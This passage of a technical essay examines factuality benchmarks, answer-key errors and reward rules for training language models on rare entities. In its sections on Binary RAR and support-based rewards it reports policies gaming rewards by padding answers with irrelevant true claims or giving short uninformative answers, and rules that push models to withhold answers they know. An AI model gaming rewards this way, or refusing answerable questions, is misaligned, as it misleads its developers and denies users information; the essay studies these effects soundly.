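A language model acting as grader may recognise the two spellings of Hryhorenko, but it will normally reject the other four answers because nothing in the key supports them. The outdated key also produces a false positive, because a policy that has not learned of the change and still names Hryhorenko earns the full reward.

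Real datasets contain similar cases. Kumar and colleagues point out that "Who was cast in Jesus?" could refer to a 1979 film or a 1999 television film, and that Wikidata's alias lists omit many valid spellings. In SimpleQA, a question about when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at a Canadian exhibition had two correct answers, 2014 and 2015. FACTS Parametric includes the question "cristian mijares record", about a boxer, with 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws as the answer. Text from earlier in his career would give different totals, and another fight would make the answer key wrong.

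Wei and colleagues also found that two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Comparing the sites reveals the conflict, but the name of a village choir's conductor may appear on only one page, leaving no second source to check it against.

Of 100 rejected answers that Kumar and colleagues checked, nine were correct but differed in form from the listed answer, and three gave another valid answer. If those proportions hold for all the rejected answers, GPT-3's true accuracy on the rarest entities was about 31% rather than 22%, and the answer key rejected roughly three in ten correct answers.

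Another 19 answers were more general or more specific than the key. Counting all of them as correct would raise accuracy to about 46%, though some were probably too vague to deserve credit. In 12 further cases, the question did not match the triple it was generated from. These figures come from one small sample and a strict matching rule. A modern grader would accept most of the 9 answers that differed only in form. PopQA's templates should prevent most badly generated questions, but they cannot fix ambiguous names or incomplete answer lists.

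### How many of SimpleQA's answers are wrong

Wei and colleagues tested their finished set by having a third annotator answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. A ChatGPT grader marked 944 of the answers as correct. The researchers examined the other 56 by hand:

| Reason for the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 15 |
| The annotator gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
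| The annotator contradicted the source they cited | 6 |
| The question or key had a real problem | 28 |

SimpleQA's estimated error rate is about 3%. Most of the problems found in its questions were ambiguity, conflicting sources or multiple correct answers. The estimate assumes that the grader accepted no wrong answers. It also misses any mistake that all three annotators copied from the same page, which is a real possibility because Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

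The test also shows how often people agree on obscure facts. With the grader's 15 mistakes corrected, the third annotator's answers matched the key on about 96% of questions. But the researchers had already removed every question the first two annotators disagreed on, so agreement on an unfiltered set would be lower. They do not report how many they removed for this reason.

Small error rates add up when a question combines several rare facts. One question in FACTS Search, the part of the suite that lets models search the web, asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. If each year independently had a 3% chance of being wrong, at least one would be wrong about 9% of the time. Cheng and colleagues kept questions in this set only if three raters all judged the answer correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years.

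### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. They began by removing repetitive questions. The original had 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded, probably because one annotator had found an easy way to write difficult questions. They also balanced the topics and favoured questions that leading models got wrong.

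When 1,218 questions remained, Haas and colleagues compared the original sources with answers from models that could search the web. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or whose sources pointed to different answers, then another 44 with numerical answers because at least one source differed from the key by more than 5%. Together, these removals made up 12% of the 1,218 questions, about four times Wei and colleagues' error estimate. The two figures measure different things, since a key can be correct even when another source disagrees. Haas and colleagues also corrected some answers without removing the questions, but they do not report how many.

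They then replaced many exact numbers with acceptable ranges. The old rules rejected 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, because the key had 2,111,578. The key has 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019, but the new range is 8,199 to 8,365, so 8,333 now counts as correct. Of 201 numerical answers, 89 still require an exact match, usually because they are small counts, such as the number of games someone played.

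Accepting a range of answers reduces false negatives but risks false positives. A policy that gives the number of volunteers as exactly 8,333 earns the full reward, although this is 51 too high. AA-Omniscience's grading instructions are similarly lenient in one example, which accepts 1.75 metres for a man whose height in the key is 1.73. Haas and colleagues' version of the same example allows only 1.72 to 1.74.

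The corrections changed scores noticeably. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those it attempted, rose from 54.0 to 56.5 after the researchers removed questions with conflicting sources. The new ranges raised it to 58.4. To leave more room for improvement, the researchers then dropped 73 questions that leading models had all answered correctly, which lowered the score to 55.6.

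### Why difficult questions have more faulty answers

Selecting questions that a model gets wrong can raise the share of wrong answers in the answer key. Suppose a pool has 10,000 questions, and the key is wrong for 3% of them. A model answers half of the other questions correctly and never matches a wrong answer in the key. If the researchers keep only the questions it fails, they have 4,850 with correct answers in the key and 300 with wrong ones, so 5.8% of the answers are wrong. If the model instead gets 90% of the correctly keyed questions right, they keep 970 of those and the same 300 with wrong answers, so nearly a quarter of the answers are wrong.

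The builders of all three benchmarks selected difficult questions. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues required at least one of four model answers to be wrong. For FACTS, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions for which none of five open models matched Gemini's draft answer, so a mistaken draft was especially likely to reach the human check. The checkers saw the draft and a supporting link. SimpleQA's second annotators saw neither, so their agreement is stronger evidence. FACTS has the advantage of three checkers per question, who could reject or correct a draft if they found contradictory information online.

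Selecting for difficulty may also explain part of the gap between the 3% error estimate and the 12% that Haas and colleagues removed, because they had earlier favoured questions that models failed. The same could happen in training, where a developer who drops questions once the policy has learned them will keep those whose listed answers are wrong, unless the policy learns to repeat the mistakes.

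### What experts could add

Experts would not prevent most of the problems in SimpleQA's test. Only 13 of the 41 real mismatches were the annotator's fault, and careful reading would have prevented most of those. The other 28 came from the question or its sources. An expert can help decide which source is more reliable when sources conflict. A naval historian, for example, would know which service records to consult for Nixon's retirement date.

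One AA-Omniscience question asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The benchmark correctly gives Carl Ginet. A non-specialist writing the key might well have put Alvin Goldman, who made the example famous in a 1976 paper and credited it to Ginet. Subject knowledge helps less with an individual rare entity. A historian of choral music may never have heard of the choir in Zelenivka, and a member of the choir would be best able to check the answer.

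### How the strongest models score

A single accuracy figure combines wrong answers with abstentions, and a faulty key affects the two differently. If a model gives a true answer that the key lacks, the verifier counts it as wrong. If the model abstains, the faulty key makes no difference. AA-Omniscience therefore reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, along with a "hallucination rate":

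hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + unanswered)

Models have improved quickly on the benchmark. In November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%, and only three of 36 models had a positive net score. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company where Jackson and colleagues work, has since listed GPT-5.5 with 57% accuracy on its *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard and Claude Fable 5.1 with 67% on a later version of the leaderboard.

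The company introduced a revised question set in October 2026, without the questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Together, these two figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. The table compares these results with older ones from the other tests, in percentages that may not add up to 100 because of rounding:

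| Test and date | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| FACTS Parametric, December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76 | 22 | 1 |
| FACTS Parametric, December 2025 | GPT-5 | 56 | 31 | 13 |
| SimpleQA Verified, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 44 | 1 |
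| SimpleQA Verified, September 2025 | GPT-5 | 51 | 44 | 5 |
| SimpleQA Verified, September 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 16 | 65 |

Scores from different tests are not comparable because the questions and grading rules differ. On AA-Omniscience, Fable scores about nine percentage points higher than Carbon on accuracy, but also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Artificial Analysis lists an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, which is not among the top three for accuracy or net score.

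### How much of the gap is label error

In the older results, faulty keys can explain only a small part of the gap between models' scores and a perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 46 points short of perfect on SimpleQA, and correcting the benchmark raised its score by 4.4 points, about a tenth of the gap. Haas and colleagues also report that models with tools such as web search score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified. The correct answers are evidently online and match the key, so most closed-book failures on these questions must come from the models. Some of this agreement is expected, however, because the researchers used models with search to settle the key.

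Errors in an answer key matter more for a model that rarely gives wrong answers. AA-Omniscience has no published error rate, but suppose that 3% of its keys are wrong, as in SimpleQA, and that both leading models gave the true answer to each of those questions. Fable was marked wrong on 22% of questions and Carbon on 5%, so faulty keys would account for 3 of Fable's 22 points and 3 of Carbon's 5. Training Carbon further with this key would then penalize true answers more often than false ones. This is the worst case, because Carbon probably abstained on some of the questions with faulty keys and gave false answers to others.

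Errors in the key can also inflate a score. If Wikipedia has the wrong birth year for a minor painter and the key copies it, a model that memorised the page will be marked correct. None of these benchmarks reports its label errors by the rarity of the subject, so the error rate for the most obscure entities could be much higher than an overall rate of 3%.

### What a clean key would repair

An accurate and complete answer key would prevent correct answers from being marked wrong because of missing aliases, outdated entries or incomplete lists, but it would not help a model that never produces the correct answer.

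The checks that make an answer key reliable also exclude many rare entities. SimpleQA requires two websites as sources for each answer, and FACTS Parametric requires a Wikipedia page. Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions, 30% of those remaining, because the source pages' publishers restricted how AI developers could use their sites. They note that niche facts may appear on very few websites, so a single publisher's decision can remove a fact from the set.

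SimpleQA Verified, FACTS Parametric and the original AA-Omniscience together have about 9,100 questions, while the tail in Head-to-Tail has more than 7.5 million film titles alone. Developers also can't train on most of those questions, because the organisers keep half of FACTS Parametric and 90% of AA-Omniscience private so they can still be used as tests. Generating questions from Wikidata would cover many more entities, but it would bring back the errors that human checking removes.

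Even a perfect answer key covers only the questions its writers thought to ask. If the policy writes a paragraph about the Zelenivka choir and the key lists only the conductor, the key can't be used to check claims about when the choir was founded, where it has performed or whether it ever made a recording.

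## How to score a claim on which the evidence is silent

Suppose the policy writes that the Zelenivka choir gave its first concert in 1987. The verifier searches and finds a page about the choir's repertoire and a review of a concert in 2015, neither of which mentions when the choir began. The claim could be a fact that nobody has put online, or the policy could have made it up. The verifier can't determine which from these pages, but the training algorithm still needs a reward.

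*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) analyses a similar problem in logic, where a model either proves a statement or answers that no proof exists. When the checking program rejects a proof, the rejection doesn't show whether the model made a mistake in proving a provable statement or made up a proof of an unprovable one. A reward based only on the check must therefore be the same in both cases. Likewise, a reward based only on the retrieved text must be the same for a true but undocumented claim and an invented one.

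Researchers have used three rules to score claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. The support rule rewards only supported claims, so these get no reward. FActScore works this way, and so does *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that counts unverifiable claims in long answers as hallucinations. The contradiction rule rewards every claim unless the evidence contradicts it. The no-signal rule leaves undecided claims out of the score. Most published training rewards follow one of the first two rules, though Li and colleagues applied something like the no-signal rule when they left undecided claims out of their reward model's training data.

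### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Assume a verifier that finds whatever evidence exists and always reads it correctly. The evidence is silent on 10% of claims about a famous entity and 60% of claims about a rare one, and silence is equally likely for true and false claims. The average rewards are:

| Rule | Famous, true | Famous, false | Rare, true | Rare, false |
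|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| No signal (scored claims only) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rules give nearly the same rewards for claims about the famous entity. For the rare entity, the support rule gives no reward to 60% of true claims, and the contradiction rule gives full reward to 60% of false ones. The no-signal rule avoids both errors but scores only 40% of the claims.

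On the rare entity, the contradiction rule scores true and false claims alike 0.6 higher than the support rule does, so a true claim scores 0.4 more than a false one under either rule. If the policy had to answer every question, both rules would give it the same incentive to answer truthfully.

Their effects separate when the policy can abstain. Suppose an abstention earns 0.5, halfway between a wrong answer and a right one. With perfect evidence, this gives the 50% threshold derived earlier for λ = 1. If *p* is the chance of being right and *s* the chance that the evidence is silent, the expected reward for answering is:

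- Support rule: *p*(1 − *s*)
- Contradiction rule: *s* + *p*(1 − *s*)
- No-signal rule, with a silent claim earning the same as an abstention: 0.5*s* + *p*(1 − *s*)

Comparing each of these with 0.5 shows when answering pays:

| Rule | Famous entity | Rare entity |
|---|---|---|
| Support | If *p* is above 56% | Never |
| Contradiction | If *p* is above 44% | Always |
| No signal | If *p* is above 50% | If *p* is above 50% |

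The support rule trains the policy to abstain on questions about the rare entity even when it is certain of the answer, because answering has an expected reward of at most 0.4. The contradiction rule trains it to answer even when it is certainly wrong, because a wrong answer still earns 0.6 on average. Only the no-signal rule keeps the same threshold for both entities.

Suppose the search finds nothing about Tj Singh's profession, and the four responses GRPO samples to a question about it are "visual effects", "actor", "stunt performer" and "I don't know". Under the support rule, the abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each answer gets −0.58. Under the contradiction rule, the abstention gets −1.73 and each answer gets +0.58. Under the no-signal rule, all four get a reward of 0.5, so the policy doesn't change.

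A designer can also avoid this distortion by changing what an abstention earns. If it earns 0 under the support rule or 1 under the contradiction rule, it again matches the reward for a claim on which the evidence is silent, and the Singh question produces no update. But both changes create bad incentives when evidence does exist. The support rule with abstention at 0 is the earlier case of λ = 0, where guessing always has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Under the contradiction rule with abstention at 1, a right answer earns no more than "I don't know", so the policy has no reason to answer.

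### How often the evidence is silent

In *LLMpedia*, GPT-5-mini wrote encyclopedia articles from memory, and GPT-4.1-nano labeled each claim as supported, refuted or insufficient. The judge was instructed never to treat absence of evidence as refutation. If a claim dates a school's founding to 1920, a source that gives 1850 refutes it, but if the source only places the school in Paris, the label is insufficient.

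The researchers added this rule because a judge without it tends to treat a missing fact as a false one, which inflates the error rate. Even with the rule, their software had to change 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient" because the judge's own explanation contained phrases such as "does not mention". When a human annotator reviewed a sample of verdicts based on Wikipedia, agreement with the judge was lowest for refutations, at a reported 82%. That figure may be too high, because the annotator chose "refuted" only 24 times in a sample where the judge had chosen it 33 times, which would put agreement at 73% or less.

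*LLMpedia* groups its subjects by their distance in links from the engineer Vannevar Bush, rather than by page views. It began with an article on Bush and turned the links in each article into subjects for further ones. Distance is a rough substitute for rarity. All ten subjects sampled one link away had a Wikipedia page, compared with 51% of those six links away. The table gives percentages of claims, averaged over articles. The last column counts only claims that the evidence supported or contradicted.

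| Subjects | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient | Supported, of decided claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia subjects | 86.0 | 0.8 | 13.3 | 98.6 |
| One link from Bush | 94.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 97.9 |
| Three links | 80.3 | 0.6 | 19.1 | 98.7 |
| Six links | 56.0 | 1.0 | 43.0 | 96.5 |
| Random sample, with a Wikipedia page | 68.4 | 1.2 | 30.5 | 97.1 |
| Random sample, no Wikipedia page, web evidence | 57.6 | 0.6 | 41.8 | 98.3 |

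The scoring rules give different results for these articles. GPT-5-mini's score drops from 94% at one link to 56% at six under the support rule, but rises from 98% to 99% under the contradiction rule. The no-signal score, in the last column, barely changes.

The last row leaves out the 28% of subjects outside Wikipedia for which the search found no usable page. If we count the evidence as silent on every claim about those subjects, it is silent on about 58% of all claims about subjects outside Wikipedia. The 60% in the invented example is therefore realistic for such entities.

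*LLMpedia* concludes that the model does not state more falsehoods about remote subjects, and that the evidence covers less of what the model knows about them. The figures are consistent with this but can't establish it, because nobody knows how many of the claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts are true. At six links, the share of true claims could be from 56% to 99%. Many of the unresolved claims are probably wrong, since models know less about rare entities, but the Wikipedia check used only the subject's own page and would have missed true facts recorded elsewhere.

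### Verifiers that mistake silence for support

The example assumed that the verifier can recognise when the evidence neither supports nor refutes a claim, but that ability depends heavily on training. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained verifiers on scientific claims from the SciFact dataset. Every verifier learned the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", but they varied the evidence paired with the last label.

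Some verifiers were trained on "not enough information" examples in which the only evidence was an empty placeholder. They labelled new placeholder examples perfectly. Researchers then tested one of these models on 54 cases in which people had confirmed that the evidence was related to the claim but did not settle it. The model labelled none of them correctly and mostly answered "supported". Training with unrelated passages instead of placeholders raised the share labelled correctly to 22%, but the model still labelled 57% of the cases "supported". Training with a mixture of five kinds of insufficient evidence raised the correct share to 92%.

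A general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, recognised 96% of the cases without special training, though partly because it used the label too often. It recognised 1% after fine-tuning on placeholders and 86% after fine-tuning on the mixture, which also corrected the overuse. The sample was small, at 54 scientific claims, and none of this work was about rare entities. But the placeholder-trained verifiers failed in the same way on subsets of two Wikipedia datasets, and a search for a little-known person often returns only related text.

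Mistaking silent evidence for support matters more than the choice of rule. If the verifier classifies a page about John Carter's visual effects team as supporting a claim about Singh's birthplace, all three rules give the full reward.

Researchers have tried to prevent this by training verifiers on evidence with the important part missing. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) introduced a method for deleting information from a passage while keeping the text fluent. The paper compared what models and people considered sufficient evidence, and found that training on contrasting examples improved both the recognition of insufficient evidence and the verdicts. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) uses paired examples to train the verifier to give the correct verdict when it has the full evidence and abstain when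 the supporting text is removed. Qiu and colleagues' findings suggest that such training works best if the remaining text is still about the claim's subject.

A verifier can also return "not enough information" too often. Pavlíček and colleagues found that the rules their software used to overturn doubtful verdicts lowered accuracy on the real-world AVeriTeC claims by six points, to 65%. They also note that in a recent shared task on such claims, no system scored above 0.1 on those with insufficient or conflicting evidence. A mistaken "not enough information" withholds the reward from a true claim under the support rule and allows a false claim to be rewarded under the contradiction rule.

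### Training with the contradiction rule

The most complete test of the contradiction rule in training is by Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their method, Binary RAR (for "retrieval-augmented reward"), gives one score to the whole answer:

*r* = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved text, and 0 otherwise

For each training prompt, the researchers stored up to ten web pages in advance and dropped prompts with fewer than three. During training, BM25 selects eight passages from these pages, and the verifier, Qwen3-32B, compares them with the full answer in a single pass. Because the verifier doesn't extract separate claims, this was two to four times as fast as a reward based on VeriScore. The researchers instructed the verifier to give a 1 to an answer that includes information missing from the passages, as long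 as nothing contradicts it. An answer of "I don't know" also scores 1.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and compared four versions of the model. In the table, AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. All figures are percentages:

| Reward used in training | Unsupported claims in biographies | Wrong answers on PopQA | AlpacaEval |
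|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 71.2 | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, rated by a model | 80.4 | 68.8 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 51.7 | 43.6 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 26.8 | 53.9 |

On PopQA, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions and answered 18.0% correctly. Judging by the paper's figures, the original model abstained on about 8% and answered about 20% correctly. Abstentions therefore rose by roughly 47 percentage points while correct answers fell by between two and three, so the model had learned fairly well which answers to withhold. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model had not forgotten what it knew.

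Biographies changed in a similar way. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. This evaluation used the support rule, so the deleted claims were unsupported but not necessarily false. If the contradiction rule encouraged unverifiable claims, we would expect the trained model to do badly on this test, which gives no credit for them.

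This is probably because Binary RAR gives no extra reward for additional claims. A claim the evidence doesn't address is safe, but so is leaving it out, and any claim the policy adds might contradict a passage. The pressure to cut claims should still be weaker for rare entities. Suppose each claim is 50% likely to be false and the evidence is silent as often as in the invented example. A claim about the famous entity then has a 45% chance of contradicting the evidence, compared with 20% for the rare one. An answer with five such claims passes about 5% of the time for the famous entity and 33% for the rare one.

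### What happens when the design changes

Chen and colleagues also tried a version of VeriScore that rewards the share of claims the evidence does not contradict. They expected this to reduce noise from bad searches, because if all the retrieved text is irrelevant, every answer gets the same reward. But the policy learned to write true statements that were less relevant to the question, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Adding such statements can raise the reward without correcting any errors. An answer with two contradicted claims out of ten scores 0.8, and adding ten uncontradicted claims raises it to 0.9, while binary RAR gives both versions 0.

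Rewards based on support have the same weakness as CorVer's counts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) finds that FactGRPO, a reward that depends mainly on the numbers of supported and total claims, gives a true but irrelevant claim as much credit as a relevant one. The policy can then earn more reward by writing about something better documented than the rare entity.

Two other variants also did worse than Binary RAR. One converted VeriScore to a binary reward by requiring at least half the claims to be supported, and the other had the verifier rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method works because it combines a binary score with a judgement of the whole answer, so the contradiction rule alone is evidently not enough.

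The method also depends on the KL penalty. The training objective is the reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy's answers have drifted from the original model's. With β at 0.001, the policy learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which almost never contradict anything. The example predicts this weakness, because when abstaining earns as much as a correct answer, only the penalty gives the policy a reason to keep answering. Raising β to 0.003 prevented the problem. The paper is unclear about how much penalty is needed, because it also lists 0.001 for the main Qwen3-8B run. The test of different penalties may have used the smaller Qwen3-4B, for which the paper lists 0.003.

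### The best case for each rule

The case for the support rule is strongest when false claims are harder to contradict than true claims are to support. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) discusses the claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks. Fact-checkers had no document proving that no sharks would die, so they challenged the reasoning behind the claim. An invented anecdote about an obscure person is similarly hard to contradict, because nobody writes a page to deny it.

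Suppose the evidence about a rare entity is silent on 40% of true claims but 80% of false ones. The support rule then gives true claims an average reward 0.6 higher than false ones, while the contradiction rule gives them one only 0.2 higher. Silence would be a reason to doubt a claim. The audit by Fan and colleagues suggests that it is, since only 23% of sentences whose subject and object never appeared together in Wikipedia were correct. Questions with a single answer are different, because a page that gives someone's birth date supports the right date and contradicts every other one. The argument for the support rule is therefore stronger for long biographies than for short questions.

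Penalizing claims for which the search finds no evidence also penalizes true claims when the search fails. When annotators checked 500 claims for *HalluLens*, they found that the search had failed to supply relevant evidence for 15.4% of them.

The contradiction rule protects true facts that few people have recorded, and Binary RAR shows that the rule can reduce errors without much loss of knowledge. A developer who wants the policy to state what it has learned about a village choir has good reason to prefer this rule. However, Chen and colleagues report only averages for PopQA, so the remaining 26.8% of wrong answers could be concentrated among the least popular entities, where the evidence would seldom have contradicted a guess.

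The main argument for the no-signal rule is that it assumes nothing about claims the verifier can't check. The policy learns when to abstain by training on claims that have evidence, and it may apply the same caution to claims that don't. But this works only if the policy's estimates of its own reliability carry over from documented entities to undocumented ones. The rule also creates a loophole in long answers, because an answer with one supported claim and twenty uncheckable ones gets a perfect score.

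Silence sometimes justifies a verdict. A complete cast list for *John Carter* that omits Singh refutes the claim that he acted in the film, though not the claim that he is an actor. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), which tests whether language models make this distinction, accepts a negative answer only if the source is complete for the exact question. A list complete for another person or period doesn't count. A verifier could apply this exception under any of the three rules, but it would have to identify which sources are complete, and few rare entities have such sources.

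### An experiment that would decide between the rules

A fair comparison would train copies of one model, changing only how the reward scores claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Every copy would have the same verifier, questions, KL penalty and reward for abstaining, and the rules would either all score individual claims or all score whole answers. The test questions would need independently checked answers and would cover entities from the most to the least mentioned in training text. For each frequency group, the researchers would report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, along with accuracy when the model has to answer.

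The example implies that, with abstention scored at 0.5, the support rule will make the model withhold many answers about rare entities that it gets right when forced to answer. Under the contradiction rule, the model should keep giving most of its wrong answers about them. The no-signal rule should do better on both counts, but the model should learn more slowly because fewer questions affect the policy.

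The policy knows less about rare entities than about popular ones, and less evidence exists about them. To separate the two effects, the researchers could hide documents about popular entities until the evidence was silent on them as often as on rare ones, then repeat the training. If the same errors appeared for popular entities, silence would be the cause.

For long answers, the claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts would also need checking. People with access to archives, local newspapers or the subjects themselves could find out how many of these claims are true in each popularity group. If most of those about rare entities were true, the support rule would be discarding knowledge that the model has. If most were invented, the support rule would be the better choice for biographies, even though it penalises some true claims.

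## Whether training survives wrong rewards on rare entities

Some rewards about rare entities will be wrong, whichever rule a developer chooses for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Training can still work if the verifier errs at random and rewards correct answers more often than wrong ones, because its errors should largely cancel out over many updates.

### When errors only slow training down

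Suppose the verifier's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. It accepts correct answers at a true-positive rate, TPR, and wrong ones at a false-positive rate, FPR. An accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, so these rates are also the average rewards. The gap between them is

*J* = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, which doesn't change the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers. It then divides by the standard deviation σ, which makes the gap *J*/σ. Since σ is positive, training makes correct answers more likely when *J* is above zero and less likely when it is below zero. At zero, training has no average direction.

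Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to predict how the policy's chance of giving a wrong answer, *p*, changes during training. With one possible correct answer and one possible wrong one, the equation is

rate of change of *p* = −η · (*J*/σ) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate. If *J* stays positive, *p* falls towards zero however noisy the rewards are, and the noise affects only the speed. By their estimate, a verifier with a *J* of 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one.

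Researchers tested whether training survives wrong rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and randomly reversing some of the verdicts from the test programs. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| *J* | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
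| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change matched the prediction, although false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same *J*. Training stopped after two passes through the data, so the experiment does not show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one. Rad and colleagues switched off the KL penalty. Their theory predicts that with the penalty on, training settles before *p* reaches zero, and a lower *J* leaves more wrong answers permanently.

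A developer who knows the error rates can also correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. One, the backward correction, replaces each reward *r* with (*r* − FPR)/*J*. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.12 and a rejected one gets −0.06. The average reward is then exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, as with a perfect verifier.

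The forward correction requires only the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, here 10%. It gives accepted answers a weight of 0.1 and rejected ones −0.9, so the average weight is zero for correct answers and −0.85 for wrong ones. The policy improves because its wrong answers become less likely. Both corrections must skip GRPO's normalisation, since subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would undo them.

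Cai and colleagues tried the forward correction on a rule-based mathematics checker that sometimes rejects correct answers. A small language model rechecked a sample of the rejections to estimate how often this happened. The correction raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points for the four models they trained. Using a language model's verdicts directly as the reward did worse than the uncorrected checker for all four.

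*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one of the studies, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark even when rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 76% without reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although *J* was still 0.4.

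This evidence comes mostly from mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The subject matters because a method learned on one mathematics problem helps with others, so correct rewards on other problems can make up for a wrong one. Correct rewards on other facts do little to make up for a wrong reward on a rare fact such as Tj Singh's profession.

### The same verifier with fewer correct answers

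The verifier described earlier, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, has a high *J* of 0.85. If the policy answers a question correctly 70% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the verifier rewards 630 correct ones and 15 wrong ones, so about 98% of the rewards go to correct answers. If the policy is right only 1% of the time, the same verifier rewards 9 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones, so only about 15% of the rewards go to correct answers.

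The table extends this to GRPO with 16 sampled answers per question, assuming that the verifier's errors are independent:

| Policy's chance of being right | Rewards that are deserved | Groups with a correct answer | Groups with no correct answer but at least one reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 98% | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 67% | 81% | 10% |
| 1% | 15% | 15% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2% | 55% |

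When 1% of sampled answers are correct, about 85% of groups contain no correct answer, and any difference in reward within those groups is verifier error. These groups would leave the policy unchanged if the verifier were perfect, but it accepts at least one wrong answer in more than half of them, which changes the policy. Roughly three quarters of the groups that produce an update contain no correct answer.

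GRPO's normalisation also makes each of these updates large. When only one answer out of 16 earns a reward, its advantage is +3.87, whether or not the answer is correct. If ten of the 16 earn a reward, each gets an advantage of only +0.77. A false positive about a rare entity can therefore move the policy about five times as far as one about a popular entity.

None of this changes the sign of *J*. Suppose a question asks for someone's birthday and the policy guesses a different date almost every time. If training returns to the question ten times and samples 160 answers in total, one or two are correct and about 158 are wrong. The verifier rewards about eight of the wrong ones. A wrong date rewarded by luck becomes more common, but the verifier then rejects it 19 times out of 20. It accepts the correct date nine times out of ten, so training favours the correct date in the long run.

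However, learning may take a very long time. In the equation from Rad and colleagues, progress with this verifier is more than 200 times slower when the policy is right 1% of the time than when it is right 70% of the time. Even with a perfect verifier, it would be about 100 times slower. A KL penalty can also hold the policy near its starting point, because the reward has so little effect there. If the policy never produces the correct answer, no value of *J* helps.

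### Errors that repeat

The birthday example assumed that the verifier's errors are independent. With rare entities, the same error is likely to recur. If a search for a person returns a namesake's page, it will probably return the same page for the next sampled answer. A judge that accepts "actor" for Singh because it is plausible will accept it again, and a wrong answer key stays wrong throughout training.

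Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors systematic, meaning they depend on the question or the content of the answer as well as on whether the answer is correct, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. The researchers tested this on sums with decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly and decide which mistakes the verifier would make.

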